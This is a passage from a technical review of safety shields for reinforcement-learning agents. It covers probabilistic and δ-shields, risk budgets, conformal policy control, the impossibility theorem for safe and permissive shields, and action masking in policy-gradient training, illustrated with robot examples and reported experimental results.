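
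In Pac-Man, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the return from 0.81 to 0.86. But the logic program grows exponentially with the number of steps, and evaluating it took 0.01 seconds for one step and 27 seconds for four.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this drawback by weighting whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. The weight is the probability that every step of the manoeuvre is safe, which the agent learns from experience. Three steps that are each safe with probability 0.9 give a weight of 0.73, if the risks are independent. On a simulated city map, an agent that learned these weights during training had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent choosing among the same manoeuvres, and 83% fewer than an agent penalised for violations during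 training. The tests assumed correct rules and perfect sensors.

### Turning risk back into an active set

Many designers estimate risk but still want a list of permitted actions. The pre-shield described earlier permits an action if its risk is within a fixed limit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, point out that in some states every action may carry a large risk, so a fixed limit can leave the agent with no permitted actions.

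Their δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available. With risk(s,a) again assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, an action passes if

δ · risk(s,a) ≤ min_b risk(s,b)

The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 all actions pass. Suppose a trolley is coming up behind the robot, so that waiting has a risk of 0.05, creeping 0.1 and going forward 0.4. With δ = 0.5, the highest permitted risk is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so *creep* and *wait* pass. With δ = 0.1, the highest permitted risk is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so all three actions pass.

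The safest action always passes, so the active set is never empty. However, because the limit is relative, it allows the most risk in the most dangerous states. If the safest action had a risk of 0.3, δ = 0.5 would permit a risk of 0.6. The rule also applies to each step separately, so it does not limit the total risk of a run.

Brorholt and colleagues combine both kinds of limit. Their shield applies a fixed limit on risk as long as at least one action meets it. Otherwise, it allows every action whose risk is within a set margin of the lowest.

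Jansen and colleagues calculated risks over the next ten steps, partly because the probability of a violation over unlimited time is often 1. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, the shield raised the agent's win rate over 300 training games from 4% to 84%. It rose from 4% to 40% with two ghosts and from 1% to 7% with three. In a large maze with four ghosts, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent won, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse shared with other forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. All these comparisons are with an unshielded agent, so they don't show whether a relative limit works better than a fixed one.

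#### Thresholds on estimated value

An active set can also depend on how good an action's consequences are likely to be. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) considers an agent that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. The paper seeks to exclude actions that may bring immediate benefits but leave society in a state from which no later policy can reach an acceptable welfare level ω.

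Let Q(s,a) be the total welfare that results from taking action a and then making the best possible decisions, with a discount factor γ for later welfare. It equals the immediate welfare plus γ times the best achievable welfare from the next state. The immediate welfare is at most some maximum U. So if

Q(s,a) ≥ U + γω

then the welfare achievable from the next state is at least ω on average.

The agent has to estimate Q by simulating the future with an approximate model and asking a sample of people to rate the results. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore add a margin m to the threshold to allow for errors. They prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every action that passes meets the standard. The agent then renormalises its policy over those actions. Their published formula divides by one minus the total probability of the permitted actions, but it should divide by the total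 itself so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

The margin can easily rule out every action. Suppose people rate each state from 0 to 1, welfare is the average rating, γ is 0.9, and ω is 5, half the maximum possible total of 10. An action then needs an estimated value of at least 5.5 + m, so no action can pass if m exceeds 4.5. The part of m that covers errors in the model exceeds 4.5 on its own unless the model is within about 0.001 nats of the truth for every state and action. That would require every predicted probability to be correct to within about two percentage points, which is unlikely for a model of a whole society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer, whose result is theoretical, accept that an agent with a poor model would refuse to act.

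### Carrying a risk budget

A limit on expected cost can permit actions that a conventional shield would block. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a risky action, a safe one and a limit of 0.5 on the expected cost. The best policy within the limit takes each action half the time. A conventional shield blocks the risky action, so the policy forgoes that action's reward.

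ProSh adds a budget x to the state. This budget is the expected cost the agent may still incur. For each action a, the agent proposes a probability and a share of the budget, y_a. This share must be at least C(s,a), the lowest expected total cost after taking a in state s. A neural network, the backup critic, learns to estimate C.

If the average of y_a under the proposed policy is no more than x, the policy stands. If it is higher, ProSh mixes the policy with the action that has the lowest estimated cost. In the notation of the shorter conference version, *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026), that action receives an extra weight of

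λ = (ȳ − x) / (ȳ − C_min)

where ȳ is the average of y_a and C_min is the lowest C(s,a). The original policy keeps a weight of 1 − λ. If even the safest action would exceed the budget, the agent takes that action anyway.

At the spill, suppose a crash costs 1 and the robot has a budget of 0.15. *Forward*, *creep* and *wait* have expected costs of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the robot allots each action that amount. The average is 0.27, which is 0.12 over budget, so λ = 0.12/0.27, or about 0.44. The mixture goes forward with probability 1/3, creeps with probability 1/6 and waits with probability 1/2, for an expected cost of exactly 0.15. The probabilistic logic shield does not aim for a set level of risk, and its formula gives 23% here.

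Leaving out discounting, the next budget is

x′ = y_a − C(s,a) + C(s′)

where C(s′) is the lowest estimated cost from the next state. Anything the agent allotted beyond the minimum therefore carries over. If the robot gets past the spill, it has just enough budget left to continue in the safest way.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost over a whole run is at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

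Here x₀ is the starting budget, Δ is the critic's largest error and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Their tests used γ_c = 0.995, which multiplies the error by 400. An error of 0.01 could therefore add 4 to the limit on expected cost, while the budgets in the tests were only 5 or 10. They also prove that the method can get close to the best reward within the budget, but only in environments without chance events. An earlier method, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), doesn't need a learned critic but requires the safety-relevant transition probabilities in advance.

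ProSh was tested on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs on each. It stayed within its cost budget throughout training on the two speed-limit tasks, and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. On the two obstacle tasks, its average cost stayed within the budget, but the spread across runs extended above it. Of the five other algorithms, only PPO-Saute was consistently as safe. It got less reward than ProSh on most tasks but more on one with a hopping robot. CPO and FOCOPS got more reward than ProSh on the obstacle tasks but exceeded the budget.

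### Limiting the change from a trusted policy

Sometimes nobody can estimate the risk of individual actions, but an older policy has a record of acceptable behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control*, which Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) published in March, uses that record to decide how far a new policy may depart from the old one. Writing π₀ for the old policy and π₁ for the new one, the agent uses

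π_β(a|s) ∝ min( π₁(a|s), β π₀(a|s) )

The sign ∝ means the results are then renormalised to sum to 1. A very small β gives the old policy and a very large one gives the new policy.

Suppose the robot's old policy gave *forward*, *creep* and *wait* probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the new one gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 1.5, *forward* is capped at 0.3, and the other two actions are below their caps. Renormalising 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. *Forward* is then 2.1 times as likely as under the old policy, which is more than β because the cap applies before renormalisation. Like the quantilizer, this method limits how much more likely any action can become, even if nobody knows the action is dangerous.

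To choose β, the method reweights the recorded outcomes by how much more or less often π_β would have produced them. This estimates the new policy's average loss, where a loss might be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The estimate also includes one imaginary outcome with the worst possible loss, B, as a precaution. Starting with the smallest β, the method tries larger values until the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance α, and keeps the last β that met it. Prinster and colleagues prove that

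expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

The term ε measures how much the chosen β would typically change, in relative terms, if one data point changed. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.145. It applies to the risk averaged over situations and data sets, so the risk in a particular situation can be much higher. The proof also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

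In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of protein design. Without the method, the share of invalid proposals quickly rose above 80%. The method kept the share under control, and tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than running without it, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In three tests where a model chose its own training data, the method held violations to the target of 20%, and in some cases the model's predictions also became more accurate. A violation in these experiments wasted an attempt or broke an artificial constraint, so the results are weaker evidence for settings where a single mistake does serious harm.

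### How much risk to leave

Like whole-run conditioning, weighting leaves some probability on dangerous actions. At the spill, the robot using weighting goes forward 49% of the time, and four in ten of those attempts end in a crash.

Defenders reply that forbidding all risk can leave the agent with nothing to do. At the spill, a zero-risk check allows only *wait*, so the parcel stays where it is. With the trolley approaching, it rejects every action. Strictness can also lead to more accidents. In both versions of Yang and colleagues' car-racing task, the yes/no shield caused more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not account for the car's momentum.

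This is a good reason to tolerate some risk, but a threshold can do that too. In the spill example, a threshold of 0.9 lets the robot keep moving with about a third of the crash risk. The better argument for weighting is that small changes in the estimates have small effects. If the estimated safety of *creep* fell from 0.91 to 0.89, the threshold would remove it and leave only *wait*, while weighting would keep the probability of *creep* at about 0.37.

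Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, chose weighting for this reason. Their shield leaves an action's weight unchanged if its predicted cost fits the remaining budget. If the predicted cost exceeds the budget by k, the shield multiplies the weight by e⁻ᵏ, so an excess of 1 leaves 37% of the weight and an excess of 3 leaves 5%. They also tested a version that removes actions predicted to exceed the budget. The two versions had similar rewards and costs in most of the five test environments, so the choice may matter less in practice than in theory.

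The right choice also depends on how much harm a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits when one violation would be catastrophic, such as a car collision or a breach of a power grid's voltage limits. It considers soft limits suitable for training in simulation, or when the system can recover from a violation, such as briefly going slightly too fast. Engineers can also combine the two, as they can with whole-run conditioning. At the spill, removing actions that are less than 90% safe and weighting the rest gives *creep* a probability of 0.73 and *wait* 0.27, with a crash risk of 7.3%.

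## Whether checking each step makes the whole run safe

A shield checks one action at a time, but the people who deploy an agent usually care about whole runs. If they accept no risk at all, a shield can guarantee a safe run and still allow every safe policy, but no shield can do both if they accept even a small risk.

### The induction argument

Krasowski and colleagues prove the zero-risk guarantee by induction. Their check follows this rule:

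φ(s,a) = 1 only if every state that a can lead to is safe and has a non-empty active set

Suppose the robot starts in a safe state with at least one passing action, and it only takes actions that pass. By the rule, its next state is also safe and has a passing action. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the robot never enters an unsafe state or runs out of passing actions. In a run of fixed length, the last state only has to be safe, because the robot takes no action there.

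The proof holds however the agent chooses among the actions that pass the check. The guarantee therefore covers renormalisation, random replacement, a failsafe action and projection, but not weighting by safety, which leaves some probability on actions that may fail.

The rule is circular, since whether an action passes depends on whether later actions pass. Engineers resolve this by starting with the set of all safe states and removing every state where no action is certain to keep the system in the set. They repeat this until there are no more states to remove. Every remaining state then has an action that is certain to keep the system in the set, which is called control-invariant. An action passes if all its possible next states are in this set. Krasowski and colleagues computed such a set in advance for their own benchmarks, so their check only had to test whether the next states were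 in it.

### Dead ends

A check that tests only whether the next state is safe leaves out the second half of the rule. Suppose there is oil on square 1 of the robot's corridor, next to the stairs. The robot cannot stop on oil, so whatever it does there, it slides down the stairs. On square 2, the check rejects *forward*, which might take the robot straight to the stairs, but allows *creep*, because square 1 is not the stairs. Once the robot creeps onto the oil, the check rejects every action, but the robot can no longer avoid the stairs.

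The backward calculation first removes square 1 from the set because no action there is safe, so the full check rejects *creep* on square 2. Square 2 itself stays in the set because the robot can wait there. The check also rejects *forward* on square 3, since the robot might slide onto the oil. The robot therefore cannot deliver the parcel until someone mops the floor.

Looking a few more steps ahead only helps with dead ends that lead to failure within those steps. If the oil covered squares 1 to 4 and the robot slid one square per step, a check that looked three steps ahead would still let it creep from square 5 onto the oil. Reachability checks can keep the look-ahead short because they also require the prediction to end in a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely.

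Alshiekh and colleagues' hot-water tank has a less obvious dead end. The tank must stay below 100 litres, and the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and there may be no outflow. At 96 litres, opening the valve passes a one-step check, because the level can reach at most 98 after one second. But the level could reach 100 after two seconds, and the agent could prevent that only by breaking the valve rule. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, which leaves room for three seconds of maximum inflow.

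### At zero risk, the check costs nothing

Heck and colleagues define two properties for a shield with a risk limit ν, the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching a bad state. The shield is safe if every policy stays within the limit once the shield has modified it. It is permissive if it does not change any policy that was already within the limit.

When ν is zero, the full check is safe, as the induction argument shows, and it is also permissive. It rejects an action only if the action may lead to a state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding a violation. A policy with any chance of taking such an action therefore has some risk of a violation, however carefully it behaves afterwards. A zero-risk policy never takes these actions, so the shield never interferes with it.

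Alshiekh and colleagues prove a version of this result for shields built from a coarse model of the environment. Such a shield may block an action that is harmless in the real environment. They show that this happens only when the action would carry some risk in another environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. The shield cannot distinguish the two environments, so it has to block the action.

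The zero-risk check does not need memory either, as long as the state includes everything the rule depends on. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes the result from game theory that underlies this. If the agent can observe the current state, a single memoryless strategy permits every action that any safe strategy would permit. The time to compute it grows in proportion to the number of states in the game.

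Total risk is zero only if the risk is zero on every branch of the future, so an agent can combine safe behaviour on one branch with safe behaviour on another and remain safe. When the risk limit is above zero, such a combination can exceed it.

### The impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state problem in which no shield is both safe and permissive. Their example can be retold with a limit of 0.5 and these five states: a faulty lift, the first floor, the second floor, "fallen" and "delivered". The lift takes the robot to each floor with probability 0.5. On either floor, the robot can leave by a ramp, which is safe, or by the stairs, where it always falls.

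| Choice on first floor | Choice on second floor | Total probability of a fall | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ramp | ramp | 0 | yes |
| stairs | ramp | 0.5 | yes |
| ramp | stairs | 0.5 | yes |
| stairs | stairs | 1 | no |

A permissive shield has to leave the second and third policies unchanged. It must therefore allow the stairs on the first floor, where the second policy takes them, and on the second floor, where the third policy does. The fourth policy takes the stairs on both floors, so the shield allows both choices and the robot always falls. A shield that blocks either choice is safe, but it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

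Remembering the whole run does not help, because the total risk depends on what the robot would do on each floor. When the robot is on the first floor, the history contains the lift ride but nothing about what the robot would have done on the second floor.

The same construction works for other limits, such as 0.1. Suppose the lift goes to each of the two floors with probability 0.05, drops the robot down the shaft with probability 0.05 and otherwise delivers it safely. Taking the stairs on one floor then gives a total risk of 0.1, and taking them on both gives 0.15.

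The theorem allows safe shields, but it implies that any safe shield will sometimes interfere with an acceptable policy, so designers have to decide which policies to give up.

### Acceptable risks that add up

Shields that judge each action's risk separately can also fail for a simpler reason. Risks accumulate along a single path. Suppose the robot must cross a wet patch at the end of its route, where it has a 0.1 chance of falling whatever it does. Before that, it passes two shortcuts in turn. Taking either one adds a separate 0.1 chance of a fall, and the robot can skip either without risk. The limit on the chance of a fall over the whole run is 0.2.

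| Shortcuts taken | Total probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 |
| one | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| both | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

At each shortcut, taking it has a risk of 0.19 and skipping it has a risk of 0.1, assuming safe behaviour afterwards. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows a shortcut because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. It therefore allows both, and the total risk exceeds the limit. With ten shortcuts in a row, it would allow them all, and the total risk would be 0.69.

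A fixed limit on each action's risk has the same weakness. A threshold of 0.2 also allows both shortcuts, since each has a risk of 0.19 when the robot reaches it. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores the risk already taken. They chose a memoryless shield to keep the computation manageable.

Because the δ-shield's limit is relative, the shield can allow an action that breaks an absolute limit even in a single step. Jansen and colleagues' guarantee covers only how each permitted action compares with the best one over a finite number of steps.

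One way to make separate checks safe is to divide the risk limit between the steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risk allowances for all steps add up to at most ε, the risk of the whole run is at most ε, provided that a backup policy already meets the limit from the start. The proof uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. For a 50-step run with a limit of 0.2, equal shares would be 0.004 per step. Equal shares are restrictive, because an agent could not take a single risk of 0.1 even if it took no other risks.

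### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues instead keep a running total of the risk along the current path. Because this is only one of the paths the run could have taken, they have to assume something about the others.

Let low(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from s. Let low(s,d) be the same probability if the agent draws its next action from the distribution d and then behaves as safely as possible. The incurred risk of a run is

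Σₖ P(hₖ) · ( low(sₖ, dₖ) − low(sₖ) )

where P(hₖ) is the probability of reaching step k by this path and dₖ is the distribution from which the agent draws its action there. The optimistic shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk, including that choice, is at most ν − low(s₀). Otherwise, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

The pessimistic shield uses the highest possible risks instead. It adds up how far the agent's choices have lowered the worst case:

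Σₖ P(hₖ) · ( high(sₖ) − high(sₖ, dₖ) )

It allows risky choices only once this total reaches high(s₀) − ν.

The optimistic shield starts with an allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it. The second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case of 0.271, which must fall by at least 0.071. Blocking the first shortcut lowers it by 0.081 to 0.19, so the shield then allows the second. Under either shield, the robot takes one shortcut and its total risk is 0.19.

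The optimistic and pessimistic shields differ in the lift example. Taking the stairs on either floor carries a risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the optimistic shield's allowance. The optimistic shield therefore allows the stairs on both floors, and the robot always falls. The pessimistic shield blocks the stairs on both floors because it treats each floor as if the robot would have taken the stairs on the other.

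The optimistic and pessimistic shields therefore each have one of the two strong properties and a weak form of the other. The optimistic shield is permissive, but for safety it guarantees only that, at any point in a run, the choices so far could have come from a policy within the limit. As the lift shows, the total risk can still be 1. The pessimistic shield is safe, and it interferes only when the choices so far could have come from a policy that exceeds the limit. The δ-shield has neither of these weak guarantees.

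### Saturated shields

At the lift, a shield could permit the stairs on the first floor and block them on the second. This is safe and less restrictive than blocking both. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. This shield is saturated, and so is one that blocks the stairs only on the first floor. So is one that allows the stairs with probability up to p on the first floor and up to 1 − p on the second, since the total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

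A saturated shield exists for every problem and every limit, but the general proof gives no way to find one. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that approach saturation. They start with the zero-risk shield and go through a log of choices that the agent has made or proposed. For each choice, they calculate the highest total risk of any policy the shield would allow with that choice added, and they add the choice only if that risk is within the limit. The finished shield agrees with some saturated shield on every choice in the log.

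The order of the log affects which actions become available. If the log lists the first-floor stairs before the second-floor stairs, only the first-floor stairs become available. A useless risk that appears early can use up the allowance that a later, useful risk would need.

#### Why updates have to wait until the run is over

An agent can also start with the zero-risk shield and add its own choices between runs. In this online version, the shield blocks a risky choice when the agent first tries it. After the run, the agent adds the choice to those the shield allows in later runs, if adding it is safe.

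Heck and colleagues prove that adding the choice immediately, so that the agent does not lose its first attempt, can break the limit even though every shield along the way is safe. Suppose the robot reaches the first floor and proposes the stairs. A shield that allows the stairs only on this floor has a total risk of 0.5, so the update goes ahead and the robot falls. If the lift had gone to the second floor, the update would have allowed the stairs there instead, and the robot would have fallen too. It therefore falls in its first run with probability 1. Each risk calculation assumed that the stairs on the other floor were still forbidden, but the update would have allowed them if the robot had gone there. Waiting until the end of the run avoids this because one fixed shield then covers every branch.

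### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four simulated problems: a 15-state corridor with slippery squares and a pit, a power-management task in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries with about 1,900 and 87,000 states. They tested each problem with three risk limits and three agents, for 36 combinations in total. One agent was greedy and ignored safety, one was timid and preferred safe choices, and one acted at random. The offline shields used a million recorded steps.

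The table shows the results for the greedy agent with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, both in per cent. The additive δ-shield limits how far a choice may raise the risk above the minimum.

| Shield | Corridor | Power management | Small drone task | Large drone task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 / 100 | 47.9 / 100 | 24.0 / 100 | 91.2 / 100 |
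| Zero-risk | 0 / 2.0 | 0 / 77.1 | 0 / 20.7 | 0 / 16.0 |
| Pessimistic | 0 / 2.0 | 0 / 76.7 | 0 / 20.7 | 0 / 16.0 |
| Optimistic | 12.5 / 100 | 16.5 / 100 | 24.2 / 100 | 58.6 / 96.7 |
| Additive δ-shield | 12.5 / 73.5 | 47.9 / 100 | 24.0 / 100 | 13.9 / 91.5 |
| Online | 12.5 / 93.6 | 6.2 / 87.0 | 16.0 / 53.8 | 19.7 / 73.3 |
| Offline | 12.5 / 96.8 | 9.7 / 90.8 | 20.0 / 65.6 | 20.0 / 74.3 |
| Offline, memoryless | 12.5 / 73.5 | 15.5 / 92.4 | 5.4 / 23.9 | 0 / 16.0 |

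The pessimistic shield behaved almost the same as the zero-risk shield. It allows every policy that the zero-risk shield allows, so its slightly lower share on power management is probably due to inaccurate simulations. The online and offline shields allowed far more on most problems and stayed within the limit. In the corridor, the greedy agent was within the limit even without a shield, but the zero-risk shield blocked 98% of its choices.

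The additive δ-shield broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. But on the large drone task, it stayed within the limit and allowed more of the agent's choices than any shield with a guarantee. A shield without a guarantee can therefore suit a particular problem better, but its designers have to measure the risk to know whether it does.

The optimistic shield's 16.5% on power management is misleadingly low. The shield allowed almost every choice, so the true risk should be close to the unshielded agent's 47.9%. Heck and colleagues estimated the optimistic, pessimistic and online results from simulated runs of 50 steps and calculated the others exactly, so the simulations probably ended before some failures occurred. The online figures may be too low for the same reason, although the proof still guarantees that the true risk is within the limit.

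With the random agent in the corridor, the optimistic shield left the risk at about 73% whether the limit was 5%, 10% or 20%. Incurred risk weights each choice by the probability of the path that led to it. A random agent spreads its probability over a huge number of paths, so hardly any path uses up the allowed risk.

The computation was manageable even for the online shield, the slowest, which handled at least 700 choices per second in runs of 50 steps, compared with 2,200 or more for the zero-risk shield. On the small drone task, it slowed to about 300 per second in runs of 200 steps. All the shields had an exact model of the problem. The experiments measured how often the shields intervened but not how much reward the agents earned, so it is unclear whether the extra permitted choices were useful.

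### What a memoryless check can still do

A yes/no check on the current state and action is enough when engineers want zero risk and can achieve it. Where some risk is unavoidable, they can allow only the actions that do not raise the lowest achievable risk. This keeps the total risk as low as possible, so the check meets any risk limit that some policy could meet. However, it interferes heavily, as it did in the corridor.

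A memoryless check can also safely allow some risk. At the lift, a check that passes the stairs on the first floor and rejects them on the second is saturated, so memory would add nothing. Memory does help at the two shortcuts. If the robot might take both, a memoryless check has to close one permanently, whereas a shield with memory can let the robot choose which one to take.

Dropping the memory had mixed effects in the experiments. On the large drone task, the memoryless shield allowed the greedy agent no more choices than the zero-risk shield did. But on the small drone task with the random agent and a 20% limit, it allowed 81% of choices, compared with 72% for the offline shield with full histories. A random agent rarely repeats a long history exactly, so a shield that stores full histories learns little from its log, while a memoryless shield can reuse what it learned about a state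 whenever the agent returns to it.

Engineers can also put the missing information into the state, as they do for the valve's timer. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds a risk budget to the state and requires the agent to declare in advance how much budget it will have in each possible next state. Before the lift moves, the robot might declare a budget of 1 for the first floor and 0 for the second, which averages to the limit of 0.5. If it arrives on the second floor, the check rejects the stairs. The robot can still follow any of the three acceptable policies, but not the fourth. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which assumes that the shield has no information about the other branch. Here, the declaration provides that information.

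In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extend the method to transition probabilities known only to within a margin of error. They prove that every policy that follows the shield's rules stays within the limit, and that for every policy within the limit, some policy that follows the rules earns almost as much reward. The check is local again, but it now applies to probability distributions over actions and budgets instead of single actions. The agent also has more to learn. In tests of the original method, shielded agents usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones, and much more slowly on two bridge-crossing tasks where the safe route was a detour.

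## Whether the policy should be trained under the constraint

Engineers can check an agent's actions throughout training, add the check only when they deploy the agent, or leave it out and penalise bad actions through the reward. An agent that learns in the real world needs the check from the start, because its mistakes do damage. Mistakes in a simulator do no damage, so engineers who train there can choose whichever option produces the best policy.

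Adding the check only at deployment takes the least work because the training code stays the same. Engineers can also change the check later without retraining the agent. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues list a shield by Bastani that works this way. They also point out that an agent may learn more about its environment if it can try unsafe actions. However, the policy may come to rely on actions that the check later blocks.

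Suppose the robot reaches a fork where the left branch is shorter but has glassware along it. Going left is worth 10 if the robot can then go *forward*, but only 4 if it has to creep. Going right is worth 7. A robot trained without the check learns to go left, and it still goes left after engineers add the check, so it has to creep and gets 4. A robot trained with the check learns to go right and gets 7. Renormalisation does not correct this, because both turns pass the check and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

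In deep Q-learning, training with the check means changing the target towards which the algorithm moves each estimate Q(s,a). The target becomes

r + γ max Q(s′,a′) over all a′ in A(s′)

The usual target takes the maximum over all actions, so the value of the left turn would include the value of a *forward* move that the deployed robot can never make.

### The gradient of a masked policy

PPO and related algorithms adjust the policy's parameters directly, making actions more likely if high returns followed them. In the simplest version, the update for a chosen action a is proportional to

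G · ∇ ln π(a|s)

G is the total reward from that step onwards, and ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the parameters. By the policy gradient theorem, these updates on average follow the slope of the expected return. The theorem requires π to be differentiable and to be the policy that chose the actions.

For a softmax policy, the derivative of ln π(a|s) is 1 − π(a|s) with respect to the logit of the chosen action a, and −π(b|s) with respect to the logit of any other action b. Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with a single decision between four actions, each with a logit of 1 and a reward of 1. Suppose the mask rejects a₃ and the agent picks a₁.

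| Policy in the update | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The masked policy gives a₃ zero probability, so the derivative for its logit is also zero. The update leaves that logit alone.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is a valid policy gradient. In any given state, the mask either keeps a logit or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked policy π′ is therefore differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies to it. The proof covers updates that use π′ both to choose the action and to calculate the derivatives.

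### Sampling with the mask but updating without it

A programmer might apply the mask when the agent picks an action but forget to apply it in the update. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. In their example, a₃ is masked and the agent picks a₁, a₂ or a₄ with probability 1/3 each. If the update uses the unmasked derivatives, it averages 0.083 for each of those three actions' logits and −0.25 for a₃'s. The correct average is zero for all four, because every choice earns the same reward.

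The size of the error follows from the formula for renormalisation. For any action that passes, ln π(a|s) = ln π′(a|s) + ln Z(s). Naive masking therefore adds an extra term to the correct update:

G · ∇ ln Z(s)

This term moves probability from rejected actions to permitted ones when returns are positive, and in the opposite direction when they are negative. It also changes the agent's behaviour, because with positive returns the largest push goes to the permitted action that is already most likely, whether or not that action is good. Many algorithms subtract an estimate of the average return from G to reduce noise. If that estimate were exact, the term would cancel out on average, so naive masking can work tolerably well in practice.

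Language-model training can run into the same problem when the model uses top-k sampling. PPO divides the new probability of each recorded token by the old one and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a range around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the software records the old probability after the top-k cut but calculates the new one without it, the ratio starts at Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens, instead of 1. When Z is 0.75, the ratio is out of range before the policy has changed, and the token has no effect on the PPO update if its outcome was worse than average.

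The solution is to store the set of permitted tokens and reuse it in the update. Recalculating the set from the updated model is not enough, because the recorded token may no longer be among the k most probable.

### Masks compared with penalties

Huang and Ontañón tested masks and penalties in 2020 on a simple strategy game, where the agent had to harvest resources on maps of four sizes. An invalid choice wasted a turn. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid choice, and counted a return of 40 as solving the task. The table gives average returns over four training runs. The penalty results use the best of the four penalties for each map.

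| Method | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best penalty | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mask | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Naive mask | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Mask in training, none in testing | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On the larger ones, most penalised agents learned to stop choosing invalid squares but hardly ever harvested anything. Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map, while penalised agents took between 0.4% and 3.4% on the three larger maps.

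Naive masking earned high returns, and on the smallest map the agent learned to cross to the other side for more resources. But its policy changed much more between updates, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct mask.

The last row is for an agent whose mask was removed after training. The masked gradient never lowered the logits of rejected actions in the states where the mask rejected them, so the agent was not directly trained to avoid them. On the largest map, it picked a square without a unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. It still did far better than the penalised agents.

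A year later, in *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the full game, including combat. They identify masking as an essential addition to PPO, along with splitting each action into components such as the unit, the type of action and the direction. After about 60 hours of training on a single machine, their best agent beat every earlier competition program they tested it against on one map.

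These results concern invalid actions, which waste a turn. An agent gets a stronger signal from an action that harms it, but it has to be harmed to learn from it.

### Valid action suppression

Having many invalid actions slows exploration, but Zabounidis and colleagues identify another reason training without a mask goes badly. Suppose the robot starts on square 12 and has to open a closed door on square 5. On squares 12 to 6, *open door* wastes a turn, so training makes the policy less likely to choose it there. The policy network uses the same weights for every square, so *open door* also becomes less likely on square 5 before the robot has ever been there.

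Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression. It happens even without an explicit penalty if the action is worse than some valid alternative in every state the agent has visited. A penalty speeds up the suppression by making the action look even worse.

Their analysis assumes that the logit of action a is x(s)·w_a, where x(s) is a list of features describing the state and w_a is a list of weights for the action. The features of the new state s\* must overlap with those of the states the agent has visited. If all n actions start out equally likely, then after T updates, and before the agent first reaches s\*,

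π(a|s\*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

K is the sum of the suppression from each update, which is

κ = η x(s\*) · E[ π(a|s) |Adv(s,a)| x(s) ]

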